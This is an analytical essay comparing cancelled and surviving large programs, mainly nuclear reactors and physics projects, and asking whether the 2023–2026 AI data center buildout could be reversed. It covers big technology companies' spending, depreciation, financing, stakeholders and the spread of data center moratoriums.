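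His list omits data centers. Sweden and Belgium had decided to keep the nuclear option before AI's electricity demand became a serious political issue, so it cannot explain those decisions. AI matters more in Taiwan, where makers of advanced chips are driving up electricity demand (NucNet) and the last reactor closed just as the boom accelerated. Nuclear Engineering International puts AI first among the reasons the industry's prospects may be better in 2026 than ever before. The magazine has an interest in saying so, but technology companies are willing to sign long contracts for expensive power, and Italy's government has lacked such a customer.

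### What a new law cannot restore

A parliament can repeal a nuclear phase-out quickly, but restoring the electricity supply depends on the condition of the plants and the companies that run them.

Belgium's new law would allow two further reactors, Tihange 1 and Doel 2, to keep running. Their owner, Engie, has ruled this out and says running the other two beyond 2035 would be unrealistic. Germany's Christian Democrats campaigned in early 2025 to restart the reactors their country had closed two years earlier. De Rougemont and Debiez say the attempt failed because of public opposition, the Social Democrats' refusal and the advanced state of dismantling. Public opinion and the Social Democrats' position could change at the next election, but dismantling gets harder to reverse every month.

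A closed reactor can take years to restart even if nobody dismantles it. South Korea's Kori 2 stopped in April 2023 when its permit expired, although the operator had applied a year earlier to extend it. Regulators reviewed the application for more than three years before clearing the reactor to restart (World Nuclear News' *Korean reactor cleared for extended operation*). South Korea had more than 20 other reactors, a full staff and its own manufacturers. Taiwan would have to relicense equally old plants without its own manufacturers.

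Building new reactors is harder still, and hardest for the countries that stopped longest ago. Sweden last opened a reactor in 1985 and Italy has run none for almost 40 years, so the people who built their old plants have retired. These countries must buy designs abroad and train their own regulators and operators. De Rougemont and Debiez cite as a warning the delays and overruns of France's newest reactor type in France and Britain, which never gave up nuclear power.

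According to Nuclear Engineering International, Spain is the last country still carrying out a nuclear phase-out. Its seven reactors supply about a fifth of its electricity. Four are due to close by the end of 2030 and the other three by 2035. Spain holds national elections in 2027, and a new government could cancel the plan while the plants still have their staff, fuel contracts and licenses, but after 2030 it could keep only three of them open.

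## Which conditions separated cancelled programs from survivors

Governments have often reversed their nuclear phase-outs, but none of the seven cancelled programs in the table below has restarted. Each has a matched survivor, a similar program that ran into similar trouble but continued. Sweden's reactors are the match for both Austria's and Italy's, and the Super Collider has two matches, the Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider.

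| Program | Share already spent | Who paid | Who could stop it | Who gained | Substitute | Trigger | Losers compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American SST, cancelled 1971 | A seventh to a fifth | Federal government, 90% | Either chamber of Congress, yearly | Few: 4,800 jobs in Seattle | Subsonic jets | Tripled budget request, Earth Day | Yes, about $155 million |
| Concorde, survived | Little in 1964, when Britain tried to leave | Britain and France | Neither government alone | 60,000 British jobs, by one claim | Subsonic jets | New British government | Not needed |
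| Zwentendorf, cancelled 1978 | Nearly all | Public utilities | Voters | Nobody used its power yet | Hydropower, fossil fuels | Party rivalry | No, public owners bore the loss |
| Swedish reactors, survived | Most | Utilities | Parliament | Users of a quarter of the country's power | Imported oil and coal | Three Mile Island | Not needed |
| Italian reactors, closed 1987–1990 | All for the working plants, part for Montalto | State utility | Coalition parties | Users of under 5% of the country's power | Oil, gas, imported power | Chernobyl, coalition rivalry | Yes, through customers' bills |
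| Shoreham, cancelled 1989 | Nearly all | Private utility | County until 1987, then the state | One school district | Other plants, cheap oil | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | Mostly: $4.2 billion from customers |
| Seabrook 1, survived | Nearly all | Group of utilities | Massachusetts at first, later only federal regulators | Owners and creditors in several states | Coal, at a disadvantage in New England | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | Not needed |
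| Super Collider, cancelled 1993 | About a fifth | Federal government, Texas | Either chamber of Congress, yearly | Few: about 2,000 jobs near Dallas | CERN's planned collider | Deficit politics | Partly: $640 million for shutdown |
| Space Station, survived | Still in redesign | Federal government, foreign partners | Either chamber of Congress, yearly | Contractors in many states | A cheaper version of itself | Deficit politics | Not needed |
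| Large Hadron Collider, survived | Partly built | CERN's member states | CERN's Council, usually by consensus | Physicists in many countries | None after 1993 | Overrun of 2001 | Not needed |
| German reactors, closed by 2023 | All, mostly earned back | Utilities | Parliament | Users of 22% of the country's power | Coal, renewables, imports | New government in 1998, Fukushima | Yes: years of output, then €2.4 billion |
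| British reactors, survived | All, for working plants | State, then a private company the state rescued | Parliament | Users of about 15% of the country's power, naval suppliers | Gas, wind | Fukushima | Not needed |
| Lungmen, stopped 2014 | Nearly all | State utility | Cabinet | Few domestic suppliers | Imported fuel | Fukushima, protests, hunger strike | No, state utility kept the plant |
| Shin-Kori 5 and 6, survived | About 29% complete | State-run operator | President, who deferred to a citizens' panel | Local towns, national suppliers | Imported fuel | New president | Not needed |

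The share of the cost already spent does not separate cancelled programs from survivors. Zwentendorf, Shoreham, Lungmen and the German reactors had almost nothing left to build when politicians or voters abandoned them, while South Korea finished two reactors that were less than a third complete.

### Worsening economics

Worsening economics did not reliably separate cancelled programs from survivors. Rising costs or a shrinking market weakened the American supersonic transport, Shoreham and the Super Collider, but Concorde, Seabrook, the Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider continued despite serious cost trouble. Construction costs cannot explain why Zwentendorf and the German reactors were abandoned, because they were already built.

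American reactor orders provide a much larger sample. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counted 100 reactors that utilities had ordered and then cancelled by the end of 1982. These reactors made up 45 percent of all the nuclear capacity American utilities had ever ordered, and the utilities had spent about $10 billion on them. Over the same decade, utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units.

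The utilities cited lower forecasts of electricity demand in about half of the cancellations. Trouble raising money was the only reason for five and contributed to 39 others. Changing regulations contributed to 37, and cheaper alternatives to 18. State authorities' refusal to certify the plant was a reason in six cases.

The study used industry data to test whether each of these explanations would justify a cancellation by itself. It concluded that regulation would not, because its effect came through added time and cost. A lower demand forecast might justify only a delay, but it made cancellation attractive to a utility short of money, because the utility could save cash and still serve its customers.

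Economics mattered more in this wave of cancellations than in the seven famous ones. Even so, the study concluded that many of the cancelled plants could have benefited customers if utilities had finished them, mainly by replacing power from oil and gas. A company that cannot borrow enough to finish a plant may have to abandon it even if it is worth finishing. GAO reported in 1989 that the completed plants had large overruns too, so overruns do not separate them from the abandoned ones.

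Amsterdam's North-South metro line survived problems that might have ended it. Water leaked into the excavation, nearby buildings sank, and the city evacuated residents. Work stopped for several months while politicians debated whether to abandon the line. Juarez Cornelio and colleagues cite research that found they continued because they thought they were too deep in the project to stop. The sunk-cost argument seems to have worked there, although it had failed in Congress in 1971.

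### An outside body that could stop the program

In all seven cancellations, a body outside the program had the power to stop it. Five of the programs needed that body's consent to continue. In Germany and Taiwan, the reactors could have continued if the government had done nothing, so opponents had the harder task of getting the government to act.

Concorde, the Large Hadron Collider and Seabrook were harder for a single government to stop than the supersonic transport, the Super Collider and Shoreham, which best explains why they survived. Britain could not safely leave Concorde without France's agreement, no single member state could end the Large Hadron Collider, and Massachusetts could no longer block Seabrook after federal rules changed.

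But other survivors had no such protection. The House could have ended the Space Station and came within one vote of doing so. The Swedish and British parliaments could have closed their countries' reactors, and President Moon could have stopped Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Cancellation seems to require that someone outside the program has the power to stop it, but that power is clearly not enough.

Lenders can also stop a program by withholding money. A public utility in Washington State halted two reactors in 1982, when one was 25 percent complete and the other 17 percent, because it could not sell enough bonds. It then defaulted on $2.2 billion, according to Power Magazine. Private utilities had also come to depend on outside money, raising 30 percent of their new capital from markets in the early 1960s and more than half by the early 1980s.

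Owners who were freer to raise their own money tended to lose more on cancelled reactors. According to the Energy Information Administration, six reactors that publicly owned utilities were building accounted for $4.2 billion of the $10 billion spent on cancelled reactors. That is about $700 million each, compared with roughly $60 million for each of the other 94. Public utilities could raise their rates more easily, which probably let some of them keep building for longer.

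Juarez Cornelio and colleagues studied 30 abandoned projects and found that central governments almost always terminated them, and that private sponsors withdrew on their own only after events beyond anyone's control. This is hard to reconcile with the American figures, in which state refusals forced only six of 100 cancellations. Regulators influenced many of the others by controlling rates, but the utilities made the decisions.

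### Fiscal and environmental opponents in one coalition

The supersonic transport and Shoreham both faced some opponents who worried about cost and others who worried about pollution or safety. This combination especially helps opponents in a legislature like the American one, where they need votes from members who agree on little else.

The other five cancellations lacked this combination of environmental and financial opposition. Environmental damage was not an issue for the collider's critics. In Austria, cost was the argument for opening the plant. Safety concerns and party politics ended the German, Italian and Taiwanese programs without much help from fiscal conservatives. Concorde and Seabrook had both environmental and financial critics but survived.

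Juarez Cornelio and colleagues drew on 165 news articles, web pages, reports and papers about their 30 abandoned projects. Social or political opposition came first among the causes for 17 projects and was listed as a cause for all 30. Financial distress was listed for 26. Both problems may be just as common among finished projects, but the study can't show whether they are, because it excluded projects that builders had suspended and later resumed, such as Tokyo's Narita airport.

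### A shock when a party needs the issue

The political scientists Wolfgang Müller and Paul Thurner led the largest comparison of nuclear reversals in Western Europe. They began with countries that had decided on a complete phase-out or at least a moratorium, plus some control cases, according to *Comparative Phasing-Out Nuclear Energy*, a project page from the Mannheim research center MZES. Their theory chapter, *Understanding Policy Reversals and Policy Stability*, lists possible causes, including protest movements, public opinion, electoral rules, party goals, accidents and the money a country has already invested.

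Müller, Thurner and Schulze's *Conclusion*, the final chapter, tests explanations of nuclear policy against seven detailed country studies, shorter accounts of the other Western European countries, and statistics. It finds that the mainstream parties made nuclear policy part of their competition with each other and readily changed position when government office was at stake. Policy was not mainly the result of expert planning or of a fight between established parties and a protest movement. Public opinion was an important influence, but it left politicians considerable freedom.

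Austria, Italy and Germany fit this account well, but they are not an independent test of it because it is based on research into Western Europe. Taiwan is a better test, because the Kuomintang still wanted to open the Lungmen plant when protests led it to stop the project.

However, a party's need to deal with an issue does not always lead to cancellation. It explains why governments reopen a decision better than it explains what they decide. Olof Palme in Sweden and Moon Jae-in in South Korea both had reason to settle the question of nuclear power, and both asked others to decide. The reactors survived in both countries, with a promise to rely less on nuclear power later.

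Outside shocks also don't consistently separate cancelled programs from survivors. No accident preceded Austria's vote or the defeat of the supersonic transport, and no sudden event explains the collider's cancellation. The Fukushima accident led Germany to close its reactors, but Britain kept its own.

*Same events, different trajectories*, by Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, compares how France, Britain, Germany and Italy responded to the 1970s oil crisis, Chernobyl and Fukushima, using 266 documents and two workshops with nuclear specialists. The researchers identified 21 factors that made a national nuclear program resistant to change, including political support, favorable media coverage, public money and a domestic supply chain. They concluded that the condition of a program before a shock mattered more than the shock itself. In Britain, for example, the government rescued the privatized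 nuclear company British Energy after its 2002 financial crisis, which cost taxpayers more than £10 billion.

The conclusion is plausible and agrees with the German and British cases. But 21 factors are far too many to test with four countries, and Dei and colleagues chose those countries knowing how their programs had turned out. An analyst who knows that Italy's program collapsed will easily find signs that it was fragile. However, Dei and colleagues note that Austria reversed its policy without any outside shock, which supports their emphasis on internal conditions.

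### Paying the losers

Compensation accompanied five of the seven cancellations. Governments in Austria and Taiwan made no comparable deal, but public bodies owned both plants, and a government has less need to buy the consent of an owner it controls. LILCO and the German utilities were harder to deal with because they had property rights and could go to court. Compensation therefore seems to matter most when a private owner could otherwise contest the cancellation.

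American regulators made abandonment cheaper for many other utilities. The Energy Information Administration studied 33 cancelled reactors at 21 sites with losses of more than $50 million each. State commissions first decided how much of the spending had been prudent, then chose among three approaches. Under full recovery, customers repaid the investment over several years, with a return for investors. Under no recovery, investors took the loss, but income taxpayers absorbed about half of it because the utility could deduct it. Partial recovery divided the cost among all three groups. The commissions most often put most of the cost on customers and taxpayers. *Nuclear plant cancellations* points out that these groups had little or no control over the decision to build.

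Investors still lost money when utilities abandoned reactors. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* found that the stock market reacted badly to the announcements, although regulators generally treated investors well afterward. Shareholders apparently did not expect to recover everything. Utilities cancelled the reactors anyway, so even incomplete and uncertain compensation could make stopping acceptable.

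The survivors reveal little about whether payment would have ended them, because a government that keeps a program has no losers to pay.

### Defenders and opponents created by the program

None of the five explanations accounts for the programs that survived even though somebody could have stopped them. In most of these cases, including Sweden, South Korea and the Space Station, more people depended on the surviving program at the time of the decision than on its cancelled counterpart. Dei and colleagues cite earlier research that found less opposition to nuclear power in countries that depended heavily on it, because citizens feared that giving it up would damage the economy.

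Germany is the exception because it depended more on nuclear power than Britain did. The first agreement made that dependence less of an obstacle by giving companies and customers about 20 years to adapt.

Large programs also create opponents, which helps explain why dependence sometimes fails to protect them. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that scholars had focused too much on policies that strengthen their own support, and that policies that weaken it were probably common. Jacobs and Weaver (2015), in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, described three ways a policy can undermine itself: organized groups suffer unexpected losses, politicians exploit voters' fear of losses, or new alternatives become available.

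All of these have parallels in the cancelled programs. Long Islanders had not expected Shoreham to raise their bills so much, and they organized against it. Italy's Socialists and Germany's Greens won support from voters who feared an accident. Because CERN was planning its own collider, Congress had reason to think physicists could do without the one in Texas.

The argument is a theory, with illustrations, of why spending more on a program may weaken it politically. It does not predict whether defenders or opponents will win, and Jacobs and Weaver stress that the effects depend on other conditions. Daugbjerg and Bazzan, in *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining*, have since applied the idea to the termination of environmental regulations, which is closer to the question of why governments stop something.

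### Too few cases, chosen after the fact

Seven cancellations are too few to test many explanations at once, and they were not independent. Fukushima affected Germany, Britain and Taiwan. Austria's opposition leader probably hoped to copy a Swedish election victory, so even Austria and Sweden influenced each other before their votes.

The apparent cause of a cancellation can also depend on which survivor the program is compared with. Comparing the Super Collider with the Large Hadron Collider makes CERN's treaty look decisive. Comparing it with the Space Station, which Congress could have ended at any annual vote, makes the Station's foreign partners and number of contracts look more important. Both comparisons are reasonable, and neither shows which cause mattered more.

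A more serious problem is that people remember the expensive cancellations. The Energy Information Administration study covers 100 reactors, including any unit for which a utility had ordered the main reactor equipment. Utilities cancelled 72 of them after 1976, and 30 of those cost less than $50 million each. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission list includes Davis-Besse 2 and 3 in Ohio, which their owner cancelled in 1981 while regulators were still reviewing the construction permits. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023) counts 172 gigawatts of cancelled American nuclear plans, more than the country's operating, retired and prospective capacity combined.

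Most of these plants never attracted national attention. Juarez Cornelio and colleagues excluded any project that ended before construction, so their sample cannot be used to measure how much early spending reduces the chance of cancellation. The overall American rate of 45 percent is not much better as a guide. Aksoy, Böse and colleagues argue in *Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates* that it obscures the turning point in the wave of cancellations, the reasons utilities gave and the economic conditions they faced.

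A better test would take every reactor that reached a given stage, such as half built, and count how many eventually opened. According to Power Magazine, the two Yellow Creek reactors in Mississippi were about 30 percent complete when the Tennessee Valley Authority abandoned them in 1984. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, described another reactor in Washington State as indefinitely deferred at 60 percent complete, after its owner had spent $2.1 billion. But these are again examples of failure, and the United States had licensed 110 reactors to operate by the end of 1988.

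Most of the evidence also comes from the nuclear industry, which accounts for five of the seven cancellations and 18 of the 30 projects that Juarez Cornelio and colleagues studied. Nuclear plants face public fear of accidents and close government licensing, so their history may not apply to programs without those risks, such as AI data centers.

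## What has been sunk into the AI buildout, 2023 to 2026

AI data centers have already cost far more than any of the cancelled programs. Taiwan had spent almost $10 billion on Lungmen when it stopped work in 2014. Amazon spent nearly eight times that in the third quarter of 2026, though not all of it went to AI.

The biggest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta. Their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, was about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. They forecast $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026 and had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. The 2026 totals come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the companies' quarterly reports. The 2024 total is derived from its calculation that spending in the latest quarter equaled 84 percent of spending in all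 of 2024. The 2025 total comes from the technology site Tom's Hardware.

Totals for 2025 vary with the counting method. S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft planned to spend $495 billion in 2026, 61 percent more than in 2025. That implies the three spent about $307 billion that year, which would leave about $100 billion of the four-company total for Meta. Meta (2025) reported only $19.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, so the two counts probably treat leased equipment differently.

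The table gives the latest quarter in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures for Amazon and Alphabet are calculated from their growth rates. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on property and equipment.

| Company | Spending, third quarter 2025 | Spending, third quarter 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
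| Amazon | 36.1 | 78.7 | About 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 24.0 | 51.4 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 34.9 | 45.2 | 170 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 19.4 | 34.9 | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Total | 114.4 | 210.2 | 720–740 | −26.1 |

News reports of Amazon's free cash flow conflict because the company reports it for twelve months at a time. Amazon (2026) gave an outflow of $42.4 billion for the year to September. Some reports gave the third-quarter outflow as $7.6 billion, but that was the figure for the year to June in the company's previous release. The third-quarter figure in the table, $33.5 billion, comes from Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site summarizing the Financial Times. It agrees with Amazon's own numbers, because the twelve-month outflow grew by $34.8 billion between June and September, as it would if a quarter with a $33.5 billion outflow had replaced one with an inflow of about $1.3 billion.

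Amazon's capital expenditure for the quarter is also reported as $75.8 billion or $77.3 billion. The $78.7 billion in the table includes finance leases, under which a company pays for an asset over time but counts it as its own. About $51 billion of the $78.7 billion went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, and much of the rest presumably to its retail operations. The totals therefore overstate what these four companies have spent on AI, but they leave out everyone else's spending.

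### Spent, committed and planned

The four companies spent roughly $1.2 trillion between the start of 2024 and September 2026. Only money already spent is sunk, but headlines often mix it with the companies' contracts and forecasts, which involve similar sums.

According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had signed purchase commitments of $924 billion by the end of September and had another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. The total is more than five years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, although some of it is for energy and for equipment that Alphabet will resell. Three months earlier, Fortune (2026) had put Alphabet's purchase commitments and other obligations at more than $800 billion.

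A commitment protects the buildout more when the contract is expensive to leave, and the size of the commitment is a poor guide to that expense. If Alphabet could cancel a $10 billion order for a $1 billion fee, the contract would add only $1 billion to the case for continuing. Suppliers may release a buyer for a small fee while other customers are waiting for the same chips, but hold it to the contract once demand falls.

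Fortune's total included about $51 billion for backstopping other companies' data centers. Fortune described this as money spent, but a backstop is normally a promise to pay if somebody else cannot. If these are such promises, Alphabet could lose money when another company stops building, even if Alphabet continues.

Meta will invest about $8 billion, or 20 percent, of the $41 billion that two large sites in Texas and Louisiana should cost. Others will pay the rest, and Meta will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029.

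Companies can change their spending forecasts. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all expect to keep investing heavily in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars that year unless the industry deliberately slows down. SpaceX, which went public in June, plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, mainly for its Colossus data centers in Tennessee. But Tesla cut its 2026 forecast from about $25 billion to $20 billion in October, and Oracle expects its spending to peak within two fiscal years. A state moratorium would also mostly affect planned projects, since it normally exempts those already approved.

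### Chips that have to be bought again

The computers in a data center lose their value much sooner than the building does. Companies spread the cost of each asset over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. Alphabet put about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The other 35 percent went into data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

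Suppose a company spends $200 billion, about Alphabet's forecast for 2026, in those proportions. It writes off the equipment in equal amounts over six years and the data centers over 20, a period within Alphabet's range. The table shows what remains on its books, in billions of dollars.

| Years after purchase | Servers and networking | Data centers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 70 | 200 |
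| 3 | 65 | 59.5 | 124.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| 10 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

After six years, the company has three-quarters less on its books. The data centers would by then be worth $10 billion if the buildings had a seven-year life, or $59.5 billion if they had a 40-year life.

To keep the same computing capacity, the company must also replace the servers, which would cost another $130 billion at unchanged prices. Germany's reactors, by contrast, could run for decades on fuel, staff and upkeep once built. A data center owner must decide about every six years whether to spend roughly two-thirds of the original cost again to continue. Heavy spending in 2026 will therefore do little by itself to prevent the buildout from being cancelled in 2032.

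Microsoft's spending is shifting toward short-lived assets such as chips. They made up about half of its spending in the third quarter of 2025, according to CIO Dive. A year later their share was 75 percent, up from 66 percent in the preceding quarters, according to *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт* on the Russian trade site ServerNews. Spending on long-lived assets, which Microsoft expects to last 15 years or more (Directions on Microsoft, 2025), therefore fell from about $17 billion to about $11 billion, while total spending rose by 30 percent.

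Companies estimate depreciation periods themselves, and chips may stay useful for longer than they estimate. CoreWeave (2026), which rents out AI chips, told investors in August that customers were paying at least as much for its older chips as they had years before. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so because its business depends on the value of those chips, but cloud companies also report that they cannot meet demand, which makes the claim plausible.

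If old chips hold their value, it is also easier for a single company to stop, because it could rent out or sell its machines and recover some of its money. It would recover much less if many companies gave up at once, or if a government restricted the use of the chips, because the price would collapse just as everyone was selling.

Applying Alphabet's proportions and the same lifetimes to all four companies suggests they have written off only about 14 percent of the $1.2 trillion. Most of the equipment is less than two years old, so stopping now would cause an unusually large loss. If the companies stopped buying today, the remaining book value of this investment would fall by roughly half in three years.

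### Falling cash flow and rising debt

Until recently the four companies could pay for the buildout out of their profits. Their combined free cash flow fell from $209.1 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62.4 billion a year later. Amazon generated $168.3 billion from its operations in the latest twelve months and spent about 1.25 times that on property and equipment. Its free cash flow was also negative in the year to June 2022, by $23.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). By 2024 it was positive again, at $38.2 billion.

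Alphabet covered its shortfall in the third quarter by issuing $28.7 billion of debt and selling $12.4 billion of shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). The $41 billion total equaled four-fifths of its capital expenditure. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities in all. Meta announced plans for $95 billion, with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. It is also creating a new class of non-voting shares, partly to raise capital (Meta, 2026).

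Microsoft has relied on its own cash so far. It repaid $4.85 billion of debt in the quarter, and Amy Hood, its finance chief, said it had access to debt markets that it had not used. Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its 2030 fiscal year. The cost of insuring debt against default has risen across much of the AI industry and is lowest for Microsoft among the largest technology companies, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

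Shareholders reacted badly to the results in late October. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet fell almost 13 percent on October 29, its worst day ever, losing about $500 billion in market value. Amazon fell about 7 percent in after-hours trading that evening. The four companies together lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their reports. An exchange-traded fund of semiconductor companies fell 9.6 percent over the month. Microsoft's shares rose after it reported more cash and less spending than analysts had expected.

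Alphabet's fall had other causes besides capital expenditure. Growth in its search business had slowed from 17 percent to 12 percent in a single quarter, and it had lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, which include stakes in SpaceX and the AI company Anthropic. But the shares had also dropped nearly 7 percent in July, when Alphabet reported its first negative free cash flow.

The companies did not change their plans. Amazon and Alphabet kept their forecasts for 2026, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts, "We can fund this plan". So far share prices have served as a warning but have not stopped the spending. Lenders may have more power over companies with negative cash flow, as bond buyers did over the Washington State utility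 that stopped building two reactors in 1982.

### Who would defend the buildout

Public money paid for the supersonic transport and the Super Collider, and Long Island's electricity customers paid for most of Shoreham. The AI companies are mainly spending their own revenue and money that investors chose to provide, so fiscal conservatives have no annual appropriation to attack. This is one reason to think a reversal unlikely. The source of the money also affects how hard each group would fight to keep the buildout going.

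Shareholders would defend the companies but not necessarily the data centers, since the October results suggest that many would welcome lower spending, at least if cloud revenue kept growing. Their influence also varies by company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Meta's board described the new non-voting shares as a way to keep the company under his leadership.

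Alphabet's new lenders also have little stake in any particular building. Their loans are unsecured claims on the whole company, including its advertising revenue, and can be repaid even if a data center never opens. Like Seabrook's creditors, the investors who own 80 percent of Meta's projects in Texas and Louisiana depend more on the sites, because they expect to earn their money from the leases.

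Chip makers have the most to lose. Data center spending has brought them record sales, and Alphabet's purchase commitments include future orders for its suppliers. They also gain every time a company replaces its equipment, so they continue to benefit after a data center opens. The supersonic transport and the collider, which never reached mass production, had few defenders like this. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have also supported Meta's fundraising, which gives them more reason to defend its spending and a larger loss if it fails.

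Customers may be the most important defenders of the AI buildout, since the large programs that survived were often the ones people depended on. Revenue grew by 39 percent at AWS, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud in the year to the third quarter. Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for another $677 billion of services, according to *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* on the French trade site ChannelNews. Alphabet says a billion people use its Gemini app (ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026)).

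Some of this demand comes from the AI industry itself. Investors have worried that Microsoft depends too much on OpenAI, which is not profitable. Amazon sells computing to OpenAI and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income for the second quarter, mainly from its Anthropic investments, equal to most of its net income. If such customers ran short of money, contracts that now look like evidence of dependence could disappear quickly.

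Utilities, construction unions and local governments gain too, but for different lengths of time. A utility that builds plants and lines for a data center needs the center's payments for decades, and if the center closes, the utility will want its other customers to cover the cost, as LILCO did. Construction workers benefit mainly while building continues, so they have more reason to defend new projects than finished ones. A county that relies on property tax from a data center is much like the school district that depended on Shoreham. Where the tax covers equipment, the county's revenue also shrinks as the chips age, unless the owner buys new ones.

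The spending may also be creating opponents inside the companies. Microsoft offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 employees to save money, according to Finance.ua, and Meta employed 15 percent fewer people in September 2026 than a year earlier. Neither figure proves that data centers caused any job losses, but workers asked to leave while their employer buys chips may well connect the two.

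The federal government did not order the buildout but has a financial interest in it. The 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once, and Meta expected the law to significantly reduce its federal tax payments that year and afterward. The Treasury gives up revenue early and collects more later if the investment makes a profit. If the investment fails, taxpayers across the country will have shared the loss, as they did when LILCO deducted its disallowed spending on Shoreham.

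## Data center opposition and the elections of 2026

AI companies need places to build, although they do not depend on yearly votes of public money. Towns, counties and states control the zoning, the permits and often the water, and during 2026 many began to refuse data centers. They stopped projects that would have cost tens of billions of dollars, but the developers had usually spent only a small part of that.

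### Local pauses

Most local governments started with a moratorium, a temporary halt on new approvals while officials write rules. Wells Fargo counted 92 active local moratoriums in June 2026 and 374 by the end of the summer, lasting nearly a year on average, according to a ZeroHedge article republished on Freedom Bunker. By early August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). On October 7, a count that included outright bans reached nearly 500 towns, cities and counties, according to *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (Scripps News, 2026).

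Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and noise. Some research supports the complaint about bills. Cornell University researchers studied four large American power grids between 2020 and 2025 and found that data centers had raised wholesale prices, most of all where the grid was already strained. Poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

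In a Heatmap poll cited in the ZeroHedge article, the share of Americans strongly opposed to a data center near their home rose from 24 percent in August 2025 to 61 percent a year later.

Loudoun County, Virginia, considered a pause on new data center applications even though its roughly 233 data center buildings generated about $1.2 billion in property tax in the 2026 fiscal year, about 39 percent of the county's budget. In September its board voted to draft a pause of up to 12 months, then put off the final vote until after the November election. A pause would not affect the buildings already being taxed, so the board could consider one without risking much of its current revenue.

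### Maine and New York

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. Its bill would have stopped most new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24 because it made no exception for a $550 million project in the town of Jay, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). The project was planned for a closed paper mill, and Mills expected it to create more than 800 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones (CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*). Those jobs persuaded her, though promised jobs had done little for the Super Collider in 1993. The legislature failed to override her veto.

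New York's legislature passed a bill in June for a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work. On July 14 she instead signed an executive order imposing the first statewide moratorium to take effect in the United States.

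Her order pauses state environmental permits for one year for new data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. Smaller data centers and those the state had already approved can still get permits. As of May, requests to connect data centers to New York's grid totaled nearly 12 gigawatts (12,000 megawatts), more than 8 gigawatts of which had arrived in 2025. Still, AP pointed out that the largest data centers had mostly gone elsewhere, so the pause affected New York less than it would have affected Virginia or Texas.

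The legislature did not think the order was enough. On December 2, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it.

In August, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania ordered state agencies to withhold data center permits until the local government had approved the project, and required developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure. Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon asked her state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which was effectively a moratorium (DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*).

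### The Texas pause

Texas matters much more to the industry. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, is studying requests to connect more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record demand. About 90 percent of the requested capacity is for data centers. Most of these projects will probably never be built, since developers often apply in several places at once.

In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called Texas the epicenter of AI development. By July 2026 he was talking of "pushing back against these AI data centers" in residential neighborhoods, as Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* recounts. In August he ordered an audit. He first stopped approvals for grid connections, then had the state's environmental agency stop approving permits, according to La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*. Texas Public Radio dates the pause to September,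 presumably because it came in stages.

Abbott wanted to know what tax breaks the projects received, how much water they used and whether they brought their own power. ERCOT put such questions to 465 projects, and 93 percent answered. It planned to publish a formal report in December.

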